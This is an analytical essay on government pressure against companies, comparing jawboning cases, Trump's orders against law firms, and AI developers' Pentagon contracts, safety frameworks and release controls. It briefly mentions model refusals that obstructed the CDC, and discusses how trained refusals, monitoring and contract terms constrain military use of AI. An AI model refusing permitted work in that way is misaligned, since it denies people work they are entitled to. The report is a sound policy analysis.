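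A similar lawsuit in Chicago moved faster. Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an app for storing videos of ICE operations, and Facebook had disabled a group with almost 100,000 members that shared sightings of agents around the city. The app's creator, Mark Hodges, and the group's founder, Kassandra Rosado, sued in February 2026 with the help of FIRE. In April Judge Jorge Alonso found that they would probably win.

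These plaintiffs had the evidence of causation that was missing in *Murthy*. According to La Nación's *Revés para Trump*, Facebook had previously deleted only five of the thousands of posts and comments in Rosado's group, and Apple had approved Eyes Up in August 2025 without mentioning the rule it later used to remove the app. Officials had also claimed credit for the removals. Alonso treated their talk of arrests and prosecutions as "thinly veiled threats" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*).

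The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) forbade officials to "demand or pressure" the companies to keep suppressing the group or the app. The order goes further than the *Murthy* settlement, which covers only threats and attempts to control the platforms' decisions. On 13 November the government agreed to make the order permanent, as Singh reported in *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group*.

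But the officials may keep most of what they wanted despite losing the case, because neither company has to restore anything and the order covers no other apps.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Legal process before the penalty | Breadth | Openness about motive | Could the company refuse and survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Yes, in a secret court | One company's user data | Secret at first; many details emerged only in 2014 | It could contest the demand, but complied under threat of fines |
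| Apple, 2016 | Yes, in open court | One phone | Public, though some officials may have wanted a precedent | Yes |
| Amazon, 2019 | A competition for the contract | One contract | Trump was openly hostile; the Pentagon denied bias | It survived, but had refused nothing |
| Social media platforms, 2021–22 | None, and no clear penalty | Posts by a great many users | Mostly private messages | Yes; Facebook refused some requests |
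| Intel, 2025 | None | The chief executive's job, then a tenth of the company | Open | Not tested |
| Apple and Facebook, 2025 | None | Several apps and one group | Officials boasted | Not tested |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None before officials announced the penalty | All federal agencies and military contractors | Open | Yes so far, without Pentagon work |

Both parties have made demands and veiled threats, but they have not both penalized companies that refused. Bush's and Obama's officials went to court before they tried to force anyone, and Biden's officials did not carry out their threats. Amazon did allege a real penalty, but only the loss of a single contract. The Biden administration's pressure was still worse in one respect than the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, because it affected what millions of people could read about a deadly disease, and they had no way of knowing.

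Much of what happened to Anthropic had precedents. Apple had faced a demand to weaken its own product, and Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" had already made a model's values a condition of federal sales. In 2026, for the first time, officials answered a refusal by telling the whole government to drop an American technology company and telling other businesses to avoid it. It was also new for the government to accept a permanent court order against its own jawboning.

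Both kinds of case were easier to win because officials made their demands openly. Calvert (2026), in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, endorsed Goldman's theory that Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, boasted to get Trump's attention. Their successors could make the same demands quietly, and plaintiffs would then face the problem that defeated Hines.

Apple fought the FBI for weeks in 2016 over bypassing an iPhone's passcode, but in 2025 it removed the ICEBlock app on the day the Justice Department asked. Apple needed Trump's goodwill on tariffs by then, which may explain part of the change. It also had less at stake, because the passcode protected its own product and reputation, while ICEBlock was another developer's app, one of nearly two million in the App Store. An AI developer may therefore defend its own model's safeguards more stubbornly than the cloud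 companies that sell the model will.

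## Law firms: what fighting and settling each brought

Officials wanted something different from each technology company, so it is hard to tell whether those companies did better by refusing or by giving in. Law firms allow a closer comparison because in spring 2025 President Trump signed similar orders against five large American firms. Four of them sued and the fifth settled. Eight more firms that had no order against them also settled.

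### What the orders did

The order against Paul Weiss, a New York corporate firm, was typical. It suspended security clearances held by people at the firm, restricted their access to government buildings, and directed agencies to take steps to end contracts with the firm or its clients, according to ABA Journal's *Paul Weiss leader cites potential 'existential crisis'*. It also required government contractors to disclose whether they did business with the firm.

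The measures aimed at clients were the most dangerous. Large law firms sell little to the government, but many of their clients are major government contractors. An aircraft maker that had to tell the Pentagon who its lawyers were would have a strong reason to hire different ones. Hegseth's later ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic worked in much the same way.

Trump gave his reasons in the orders, and most concerned a former client or employee, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*.

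| Firm | Order signed | Trump's complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March 2025 | Represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and hired the research firm behind the "Steele dossier" on Trump | Won, 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Had employed Mark Pomerantz, who investigated Trump's finances for Manhattan prosecutors | Settled, 20 March |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Had employed Andrew Weissmann, who worked on the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election | Won, 23 May |
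| WilmerHale | 27 March | Had employed Robert Mueller, who led that investigation | Won, 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Represented Dominion, a voting machine company, in its defamation suit against Fox News | Won, 27 June |

The orders also accused firms of racial discrimination, mainly because of their diversity programmes. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, the Justice Department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said precedent gave the president authority over security clearances and discrimination investigations, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). Both points have some merit. Courts seldom review clearances, and a law firm that discriminates in hiring breaks the law like any other employer. But neither point justifies putting an aircraft maker's contracts at risk because its lawyers once worked with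 Robert Mueller.

### The four firms that sued

The four firms that sued quickly won temporary court rulings. Judge Beryl Howell blocked much of the Perkins Coie order six days after Trump signed it. Susman Godfrey also won a temporary ruling within six days of the order against it, and the other two firms won theirs sooner. By the end of June, four judges in Washington had permanently blocked the orders. Republican presidents had appointed two of the judges, and Democratic presidents had appointed the other two.

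The orders themselves were unusually plain evidence of motive. The law professor Dave McGowan said they "stated in their text that there was a retaliatory purpose" (Strom 2026, *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*). Strom reported that, as of March 2026, Trump had not targeted another law firm since the rulings. He may have concluded that he would lose, or already got what he wanted from the firms that settled.

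The government has wavered on defending the orders. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court in Washington that it was dropping its appeals. Susman Godfrey announced, "And we won." Less than 24 hours later, after news articles had called the decision a major victory for the firms, the department changed its mind, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. The court let the appeals continue.

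At the hearing on 14 May, Paul Clement, a former solicitor general under George W. Bush, argued for the firms that lawyers cannot represent clients zealously "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals". According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026), the government argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. This argument stretches the *Egan* ruling, which protects predictions about who might compromise secrets, because nobody made such predictions about every lawyer at these firms.

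One of the three judges, Neomi Rao, later sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic. The panel had not ruled by 19 November, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026). The judges could restore the clearance suspensions but not the measures against clients, which would leave the firms with most of what they had won.

### The nine firms that settled

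Paul Weiss settled first. Its chairman, Brad Karp, met Trump in the Oval Office and promised $40 million in free legal work over the president's term. According to Trump's announcement, quoted in *Ethics & Independence in Trump’s War on Big Law*, the firm also promised to drop its diversity efforts and not to discriminate against conservative lawyers or clients. Trump then revoked the order.

Over the next three weeks eight other firms promised another $900 million between them. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman each offered $125 million. In return the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against workplace discrimination, withdrew letters demanding information about the firms' hiring, according to *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025).

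Kirkland later told Congress that four people had negotiated for the administration, including two EEOC officials and Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who held no government job. If the EEOC suspected discrimination, free legal work for the president's chosen causes did not help anyone who had suffered it.

Within days of the April agreements, Trump said he would ask the firms to help with trade deals, according to a letter from Blumenthal and Raskin (2025), two of the Democrats in Congress investigating the arrangements. By November 2026 Kirkland had done $11.8 million of free work for the government, CBS News reported. It had advised the Commerce and Defense departments and the Postal Service, and worked on a $550 billion investment pledge between the United States and Japan. It had also done $18.7 million of work for other clients on the agreed causes, such as helping veterans.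 After a year and a half, all this work added up to about a quarter of what the firm had promised.

Kirkland had also declined to help rename the Kennedy Center after Trump, defend the Postal Service's handling of mail ballots, or represent a veterans' group that supported his planned triumphal arch. Its lawyer, Beth Wilkinson, wrote that the firm kept "absolute discretion" over which matters it took and had never faced repercussions for refusing. She was defending Kirkland before hostile members of Congress, but the list of refusals is specific enough to be credible. The agreement's vagueness evidently helped Kirkland, because officials could not point to a specific task it had promised to do.

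Settling did not end the firms' trouble with the administration. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, had sued to stop the campaign against law firms and wanted to see Epshteyn's communications. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed the same material from all nine settling firms and the four that had sued. Masnick (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that some of the settling firms feared an executive order if they resisted, more than a year after they had settled to avoid one.

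The agreements have also led Democrats in Congress to ask whether the firms' free work for agencies breaks the Antideficiency Act, which forbids the government to accept most voluntary services. Democrats take control of the House in January and will then be able to subpoena firms that have ignored their letters.

### Why a responsible leader might settle

Karp wrote to his staff that the order "could easily have destroyed our firm". He had reason to think so, because a law firm has few assets besides its partners, who can leave at any time and take their clients with them. Lat explains in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability* that professional rules generally prevent a firm from binding its partners with non-compete agreements. Each departure makes the remaining partners more anxious to go, as in a bank run. Several of the firms that sued told the courts that the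 orders would in effect bankrupt them. Anthropic could rely on fast-growing commercial sales during its dispute, but a law firm whose clients are leaving has no similar source of revenue.

A court victory might not have been enough. Karp's memo, reproduced in Above the Law's *Details Emerge on How Paul Weiss Tried to Save Its Own Skin* (2025), argued that the firm would still be "persona non grata with the Administration" even if it won. Officials can refuse to return a lawyer's calls even after a judge strikes down an order, and a company seeking merger approval needs lawyers whom officials will deal with.

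Karp also had 2,500 employees to consider, most of whom had no say in the decision and no part in the work that had angered Trump. University presidents are in a similar position. A doctoral student whose laboratory closes cannot wait two years for an appeal, so Columbia's leaders could reasonably decide that getting most of the university's grants back was worth $221 million.

This is a serious argument, and critics who call the settlements cowardice often overlook it. Its weakness is that a law firm also owes its clients independence. Someone with a case against the government needs a lawyer who isn't worried about the government's reaction. Neil Eggleston, a Kirkland partner, wrote to members of Congress that the agreement had not changed which matters the firm would accept (Eggleston (2025)). Clients could hardly check this, because firms rarely explain why they decline cases.

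The argument also weakened within weeks. Above the Law's *An Apologist for Law Firm Capitulation* (2025), which defended settling as a reasonable choice, pointed out that Paul Weiss did not know whether a court would strike down the order or whether other firms would settle. By the time the last five firms settled on 11 April, judges had temporarily blocked three of the orders. Those firms knew much more about their chances in court than Karp had, although four of them also faced EEOC inquiries.

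### What happened to the firms' lawyers and clients

The best early comparison is legal journalist David Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*, which uses data on US lawyers at 14 firms from 1 March to 8 September 2025. Nine had settled, four had sued, and Covington & Burling had received a narrower presidential memorandum but had done neither. The number of lawyers fell by an average of 4.9% at the settling firms, 2.8% at the other five, and 1.7% at the country's 100 largest firms by revenue.

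That is weak evidence that settling drove lawyers away. Two settling firms, Cadwalader and A&O Shearman, lost 11% and 10%. Without them, the settling firms' average loss would be about 3.3%, close to the other firms' average. A&O Shearman had merged the year before and had already announced cuts to its partnership. Milbank settled and grew by 5%, while Perkins Coie fought and shrank by 8%.

The firms also decided for themselves whether to fight or settle. Those that depend on mobile, highly paid deal-making partners tended to settle, while some that specialise in litigation fought, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Why Big Law Firms Aren’t Standing Together Against Trump’s Assault*. Lawyers in the two groups might have changed firms at different rates even if Trump had signed no orders.

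Paul Weiss later had a clearer loss. Strom reported that more than 260 lawyers left in the year to mid-March 2026, 70% more than the year before, and that the firm hired about a quarter fewer. Some of those who left went to firms that had fought. Others may have left because Paul Weiss was emphasizing deals over litigation, which Lat mentioned as a possible reason for some of the early departures.

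Clients reacted less. The *Wall Street Journal* found at least 11 large companies moving work away from firms that had settled, but the overall effect on business seemed muted, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*. Lawyers' stated intentions were also stronger than their actions. In Bloomberg Law's *State of Practice* survey (2025) of more than 750 practitioners, over half said they would consider leaving an employer that made a deal with the administration. Leaving is harder than considering it, since finding another job can take months.

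### Did other firms stop challenging the government?

Large firms represented plaintiffs in 15% of the cases challenging Trump's executive orders between January and mid-September 2025, compared with roughly 75% in a similar period of his first term. The Washington Post's *Nation’s biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies* based those figures on complaints and court records. Reuters examined a broader group of cases, those brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, and found that the 50 largest firms handled 3% of them in the second term, down from almost 9% in the first, according to Best Law Firms' *DEI and Pro Bono Crumble as Trump Bulldozes Big Law*.

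Both counts measure shares, which can fall even if large firms do as much as before. Jack Karp (2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits in *Nonprofits, Not BigLaw, Lead Legal Challenges To Trump* and found that opponents sued far more often in Trump's second term and that public interest groups brought most of the cases. If those groups filed many extra suits on their own, the large firms' share would drop even if no firm had become less willing to take such cases.

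Interviews make it more likely that fear caused at least part of the fall. Fourteen civil rights groups said that firms they relied on were hesitating, turning them down or keeping their help secret, according to Reuters' *How Trump’s crackdown on law firms is undermining legal defenses*. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that its usual large partners had stopped taking new matters "due to messaging from the White House".

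About one in five elite lawyers surveyed in 2026 said that fear of government action had affected their firm's decisions about whom to represent, according to UCLA Law. Of those surveyed, 94% thought the administration had used the Justice Department against political enemies (Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026)), and their politics may have made them quicker to blame it. But lawyers also have a professional reason not to admit that fear influences their firm's choices, so the true share could be higher.

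Some of the retreat began before the orders. One firm dropped a police misconduct case right after the November 2024 election, according to a ProPublica investigation republished in Techdirt's *Trump’s War On Big Law Means It’s Harder to Challenge The Administration*. Best Law Firms, which surveys thousands of firms, found that average pro bono hours fell by 15% in what appears to be the year before the orders. The orders therefore cannot explain the whole decline, though a firm may have acted early because it expected Trump to punish his opponents.

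Settling did not stop every firm from opposing the administration either. Milbank's partners have challenged Trump's tariffs and defended two New Jersey cities against his administration over immigration, according to ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?*. Many firms that had received no order and made no agreement took on fewer cases against the government. Seeing what happened to other firms seems to have discouraged such cases at least as much as the agreements themselves did.

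### The bargain in numbers

A hypothetical example helps explain why firms settled even though the orders were legally weak. Suppose a firm receives an order like Trump's and expects these costs.

| If it fights | | If it settles | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | $10 million | Free work | $100 million |
| Clients lost during the delay | $100 million | Damage to its reputation | $50 million |
| Further loss if it is beaten in court | $800 million | Cost of a further demand | $200 million |
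| Chance of losing in court | 20% | Chance of a further demand | 20% |

The expected cost of fighting is $270 million, which includes the fees, the clients lost during the delay, and 20% of $800 million. The expected cost of settling is $190 million, which is $100 million plus $50 million plus 20% of $200 million. The firm should settle, even though it has an 80% chance of winning. Its leaders may prefer settling even more strongly because fighting carries a one-in-five risk of ruin.

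The answer depends on several of the numbers. If the firm thinks the chance of a further demand is 60% rather than 20%, settling also costs $270 million. The July subpoenas, and Trump's renewed attacks on ABC after it had settled with him, are reasons to put that chance fairly high. If a judge blocks the order within a week and the firm loses only $20 million of business before then, fighting costs $190 million, the same as settling. If earlier rulings also raise the firm's chance of winning to 95%, fighting costs only $70 million.

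Suppose ten firms like this one receive orders at once. If all ten fight, clients have fewer safe firms to move to, so each firm loses only $20 million during the delay. Defeat would cost each firm $400 million instead of $800 million, because contractors could hardly avoid all ten. But if nine fight and one settles, the settling firm gains $100 million of business from the others' nervous clients. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

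| | The other nine fight | The other nine settle |
|---|---|---|
| This firm fights | $110 million | $270 million |
| This firm settles | $90 million | $190 million |

Each of the ten firms saves money by settling, whatever the others do, so all of them settle and pay $190 million, when they could have paid $110 million by fighting together. Justia Verdict's *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms* (2025) described the real firms' position similarly and argued that antitrust law would not stop them from coordinating.

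Karp said he had tried to organise joint resistance, but no other firms would join. Instead, rivals were "aggressively soliciting our clients and recruiting our attorneys", he wrote in the memo quoted in *Paul Weiss* (Curriden, 2025). More than 500 firms, most of them small or midsize, signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie (ABA Journal's *Which law firms, legal groups and law profs signed briefs*). None of the top 20 firms by revenue signed, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*.

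Clients can give firms more reason to fight by leaving those that settle, as some large companies did, or by promising to stay with those that fight. Universities could share the cost of a lawsuit, or agree in advance not to recruit professors from a university whose grants officials have frozen. The ABA is trying to do the same for lawyers with its lawsuit, which lets the profession challenge the whole campaign without any single firm having to come forward.

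## What pressure does to AI developers' safety commitments

While Paul Weiss was under threat, rival law firms called its clients, and AI developers compete just as hard. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Hours later, he announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) reported. Whether a safety commitment survives such competition depends partly on its form, because a contract term is much easier to remove than behaviour trained into a model.

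### Four kinds of commitment

The two limits Anthropic defended were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce them technically or directly see whether the military followed them. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon. Contractual limits still have some effect, since officials have lawyers and most would rather not breach a contract. But the government can avoid such a limit by buying from a developer that doesn't ask for it.

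A refusal trained into the model works even on a network the developer cannot reach. The government can weaken this protection by asking for a version that refuses less, or by treating the refusals as a security risk, as the appeals court in Washington let it do with Claude. Training is also an imprecise way to prevent surveillance. If an investigator with a warrant asks a model to summarise one man's movements from his phone records, the model can't easily tell whether that is the only such request or one of a million.

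Monitoring could catch the million requests, because software that sees all of them can detect the pattern. But it helps the developer only if the developer runs the model itself or gets reports from whoever does. Anthropic did neither with Claude Gov. The government can weaken monitoring by running the model on its own network or keeping the developer's staff away from the data. It often has good reason to do both, since contractors' engineers should not read war plans unless they need to.

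Promises about when to train or release a model depend mostly on the company that makes them. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. Federal officials can weaken these promises without threatening anyone, by leaving rivals free to release models that a more careful company would hold back. When officials intervened directly in releases in 2026, they mostly tried to delay them.

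### What OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The companies' terms diverged when the Pentagon wanted to use the models more widely on classified networks.

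OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but it may not let them direct autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

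That condition removes most of the weapons limit, because current law and policy leave so much to the Pentagon's judgment. If the Pentagon decides that a weapon does not need human control, the clause does not forbid it. OpenAI says the contract holds the government to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published text supports this for weapons testing, because it cites the directive by date (January 2023), but the condition about human control has no date. The difference could matter because Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite the directive.

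The original surveillance clause was also weak. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing law. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stronger wording within days of the announcement, but had not formally signed it by 3 March, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement.

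Anthropic and Emil Michael reportedly could not agree on purchased data. If the report is right, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had just refused from Anthropic. That would be hard to reconcile with the government's argument that no supplier may restrict lawful uses, because no court has settled that buying such data is unlawful.

The new text may still allow the Pentagon some surveillance of Americans. The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could read as forbidding only what the law already forbids. It also covers only intentional surveillance, so an office that bought location data to find foreign spies might argue that it had collected Americans' records incidentally. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow that.

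OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than Anthropic did. It runs the models from the cloud with its own safety software, which it can update, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military. It argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need to run a model on board. That is true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a connected weapon could get its targets from a model in a data centre. Even so, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had, and it says it could then end the contract.

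The Pentagon seems to have wanted looser safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers that define "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after the company rejected it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this one was final, but retracted that after reporters contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The corresponding passage in the 27 February contract is redacted, so the papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but don't establish what OpenAI finally agreed to.

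### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Google accepted weaker terms in April, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which cited a report in *The Information*. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract describes them as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said this wording has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions. It also promised to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, so it gave up some control over a technical safeguard that OpenAI says it kept.

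On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* described the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". Two months later Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond that standard. It is not clear whether Microsoft asked for the limits it endorsed in its court brief supporting Anthropic.

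| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What depends on the government's reading of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon refused) | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Little, since both limits apply even to lawful uses |
| OpenAI | Banned only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | Most of the weapons limit and possibly some of the surveillance limit |
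| Google | "Not intended for" use without appropriate human oversight | "Not intended for" mass surveillance | Nearly everything |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | No limit disclosed | No limit disclosed | Apparently everything |

Anthropic's wording also needs interpretation, because people can disagree about how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance. But the Pentagon could not have settled that disagreement just by showing that the surveillance was legal.

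### Did the punishment change what developers accepted?

Some developers gave way before Anthropic was punished, so fear of the same treatment can explain at most some of their decisions. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule dates from January, and xAI reached a deal for classified work on about 23 February, before Trump's post. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) suggested that Google signed because it could not risk missing a major contract after OpenAI and xAI had made similar agreements. Fear of retaliation may also have played a part, but competition would have been enough reason to sign.

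Anthropic agreed to remove nearly all its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, apparently before Hegseth threatened to designate it a supply chain risk. It has kept the two remaining limits despite the government's punishment. Anthropic therefore seems to have given up more of its usage limits because it might lose a contract than because it was punished.

The government then tried to make refusal less effective by finding other suppliers, since each one makes it easier for the military to do without a developer that refuses. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", which is sensible advice for any buyer. But according to a *New York Times* report cited by Warren, officials also hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

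Customers can push a developer to weaken or strengthen its safety commitments. The California court described Anthropic's customers and investors as afraid of being associated with the company after the penalties, but not as asking it to drop its limits. OpenAI faced pressure in the other direction. The Decoder reported that some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store, and that OpenAI employees publicly questioned the Pentagon deal. The stronger surveillance clause followed within days, so public pressure can apparently improve a safety commitment, at least on paper.

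Google's employees were less successful. More than 900 had called on the company to support Anthropic's limits. In April more than 600, many of them from its DeepMind laboratory, asked it to refuse all classified work because Google could not know how the military used its models. Google signed its contract the same day. In 2018 thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a military AI programme, and Google chose not to renew that contract. This time the deals went ahead. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over them.

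### The "woke AI" order and standard contract terms

A standard purchasing clause can affect every supplier without an official threatening any of them. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies not to buy AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", which made the values trained into a model a condition of selling to the government. In December the White House budget office issued guidance requiring suppliers to disclose more about their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The order was not a response to the dispute with Anthropic, which became public months later.

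In March 2026, just after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that went much further than the order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbidden the system to refuse a task because of the developer's "discretionary policies". Civilian agencies would in effect have adopted the term Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon.

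The draft did not require developers to retrain their models, so it would have overridden usage policies, and probably filters that block requests for policy reasons, but left many trained refusals in place. A developer determined to keep a limit would have had good reason to take it out of the contract and train it into the model, where the government would have found it harder to read.

Under the same draft, the contractor's staff could have looked at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents. This limit would have helped keep citizens' tax and medical records private, but it would also have made it harder for the company to investigate misuse by an agency.

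Companies objected strongly. The version GSA published in June limited the government's licence to the work described in each contract. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, also dropped most of the language about ideology. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that they must also tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's guardrails. This requirement is a modest gain for safety.

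The final clause still gives officials some power over a developer's choices. They can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause also overrides any company policy that conflicts with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", quoted in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*. Trump called Anthropic "woke" over its two limits, so an official might well describe a model's refusal to help with surveillance as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the final wording left much less room for political pressure than the first draft, but still "a little bit".

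GSA's retreat suggests that developers do better when they object together. Many companies and civil liberties groups criticised the drafts, so no single company stood out as a target. They were also answering a public request for comments, whereas Anthropic was negotiating alone against a deadline. But their success does not prove that officials cared about safety limits, because many of the complaints were about intellectual property, foreign components and paperwork.

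### Changes to published safety frameworks

Anthropic weakened its main safety framework during its dispute with the Pentagon. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, the company published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version no longer promised to do this regardless of what competitors did. It added a list of safety goals and regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

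The Pentagon probably did not cause the change, even though it came on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic must have been working on the new version before then, and Hegseth was demanding freedom to use Claude, not faster training or earlier releases. The company said it made the change because pausing alone would do little good while less careful rivals continued, and because the federal government had not set safety rules for everyone. Government inaction therefore contributed to the change.

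Other developers had also loosened their published policies before 2026. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, under President Biden, and Google dropped its weapons pledge a year later. Neither faced a penalty like Anthropic's. Commercial opportunity can evidently weaken a safety commitment even when no official is trying to punish anyone, so not all of the weaker terms of 2026 are evidence of retaliation.

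### Do a developer's own limits deserve protection?

These changes support the view that limits companies set for themselves deserve no special protection. If a company may drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, it is odd to treat the promise as a public safeguard that the government must respect. Companies can also choose bad limits or apply good ones badly, as the refusals that obstructed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed.

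Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects to companies setting any military limits. She told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and guardrails in war are "ultimately state obligations". But she also worried about the prospect of military models with few safeguards, so unlike Michael, she is not asking developers to defer to the Pentagon. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed his company's amended contract but said the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", TechRadar reported.

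This view is persuasive about who should have the final say, but it does not justify punishing a developer in the meantime. The developer's knowledge of its own system is useful even if its promises are unreliable. For example, Anthropic may be right that Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets, even if it is wrong about surveillance policy.

The limits had little direct effect, because the Pentagon obtained other models on looser terms. Even if the Pentagon had signed Anthropic's contract, the company could not have checked whether the military was complying. OpenAI's monitoring is an improvement, but it depends on a company reporting misuse by a valuable customer. An inspector general or congressional committee with access to classified records would be in a better position to detect misuse, whichever developer's model the military was using.

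## Federal control over model releases: regulation or reprisal?

Pentagon officials objected that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models because officials thought one of them was too easy to misuse. An order like this can cut a developer off from all of a model's customers, rather than just the government work it loses under a supply chain designation.

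### The voluntary framework

Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials since April because it could find and exploit software flaws. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI czar David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

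Under the Federal Register text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. That release ends the 30-day period and can come well before the public launch.

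The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and it says nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the President could not have imposed licensing anyway without a statute authorising it.

### How Anthropic lost its newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

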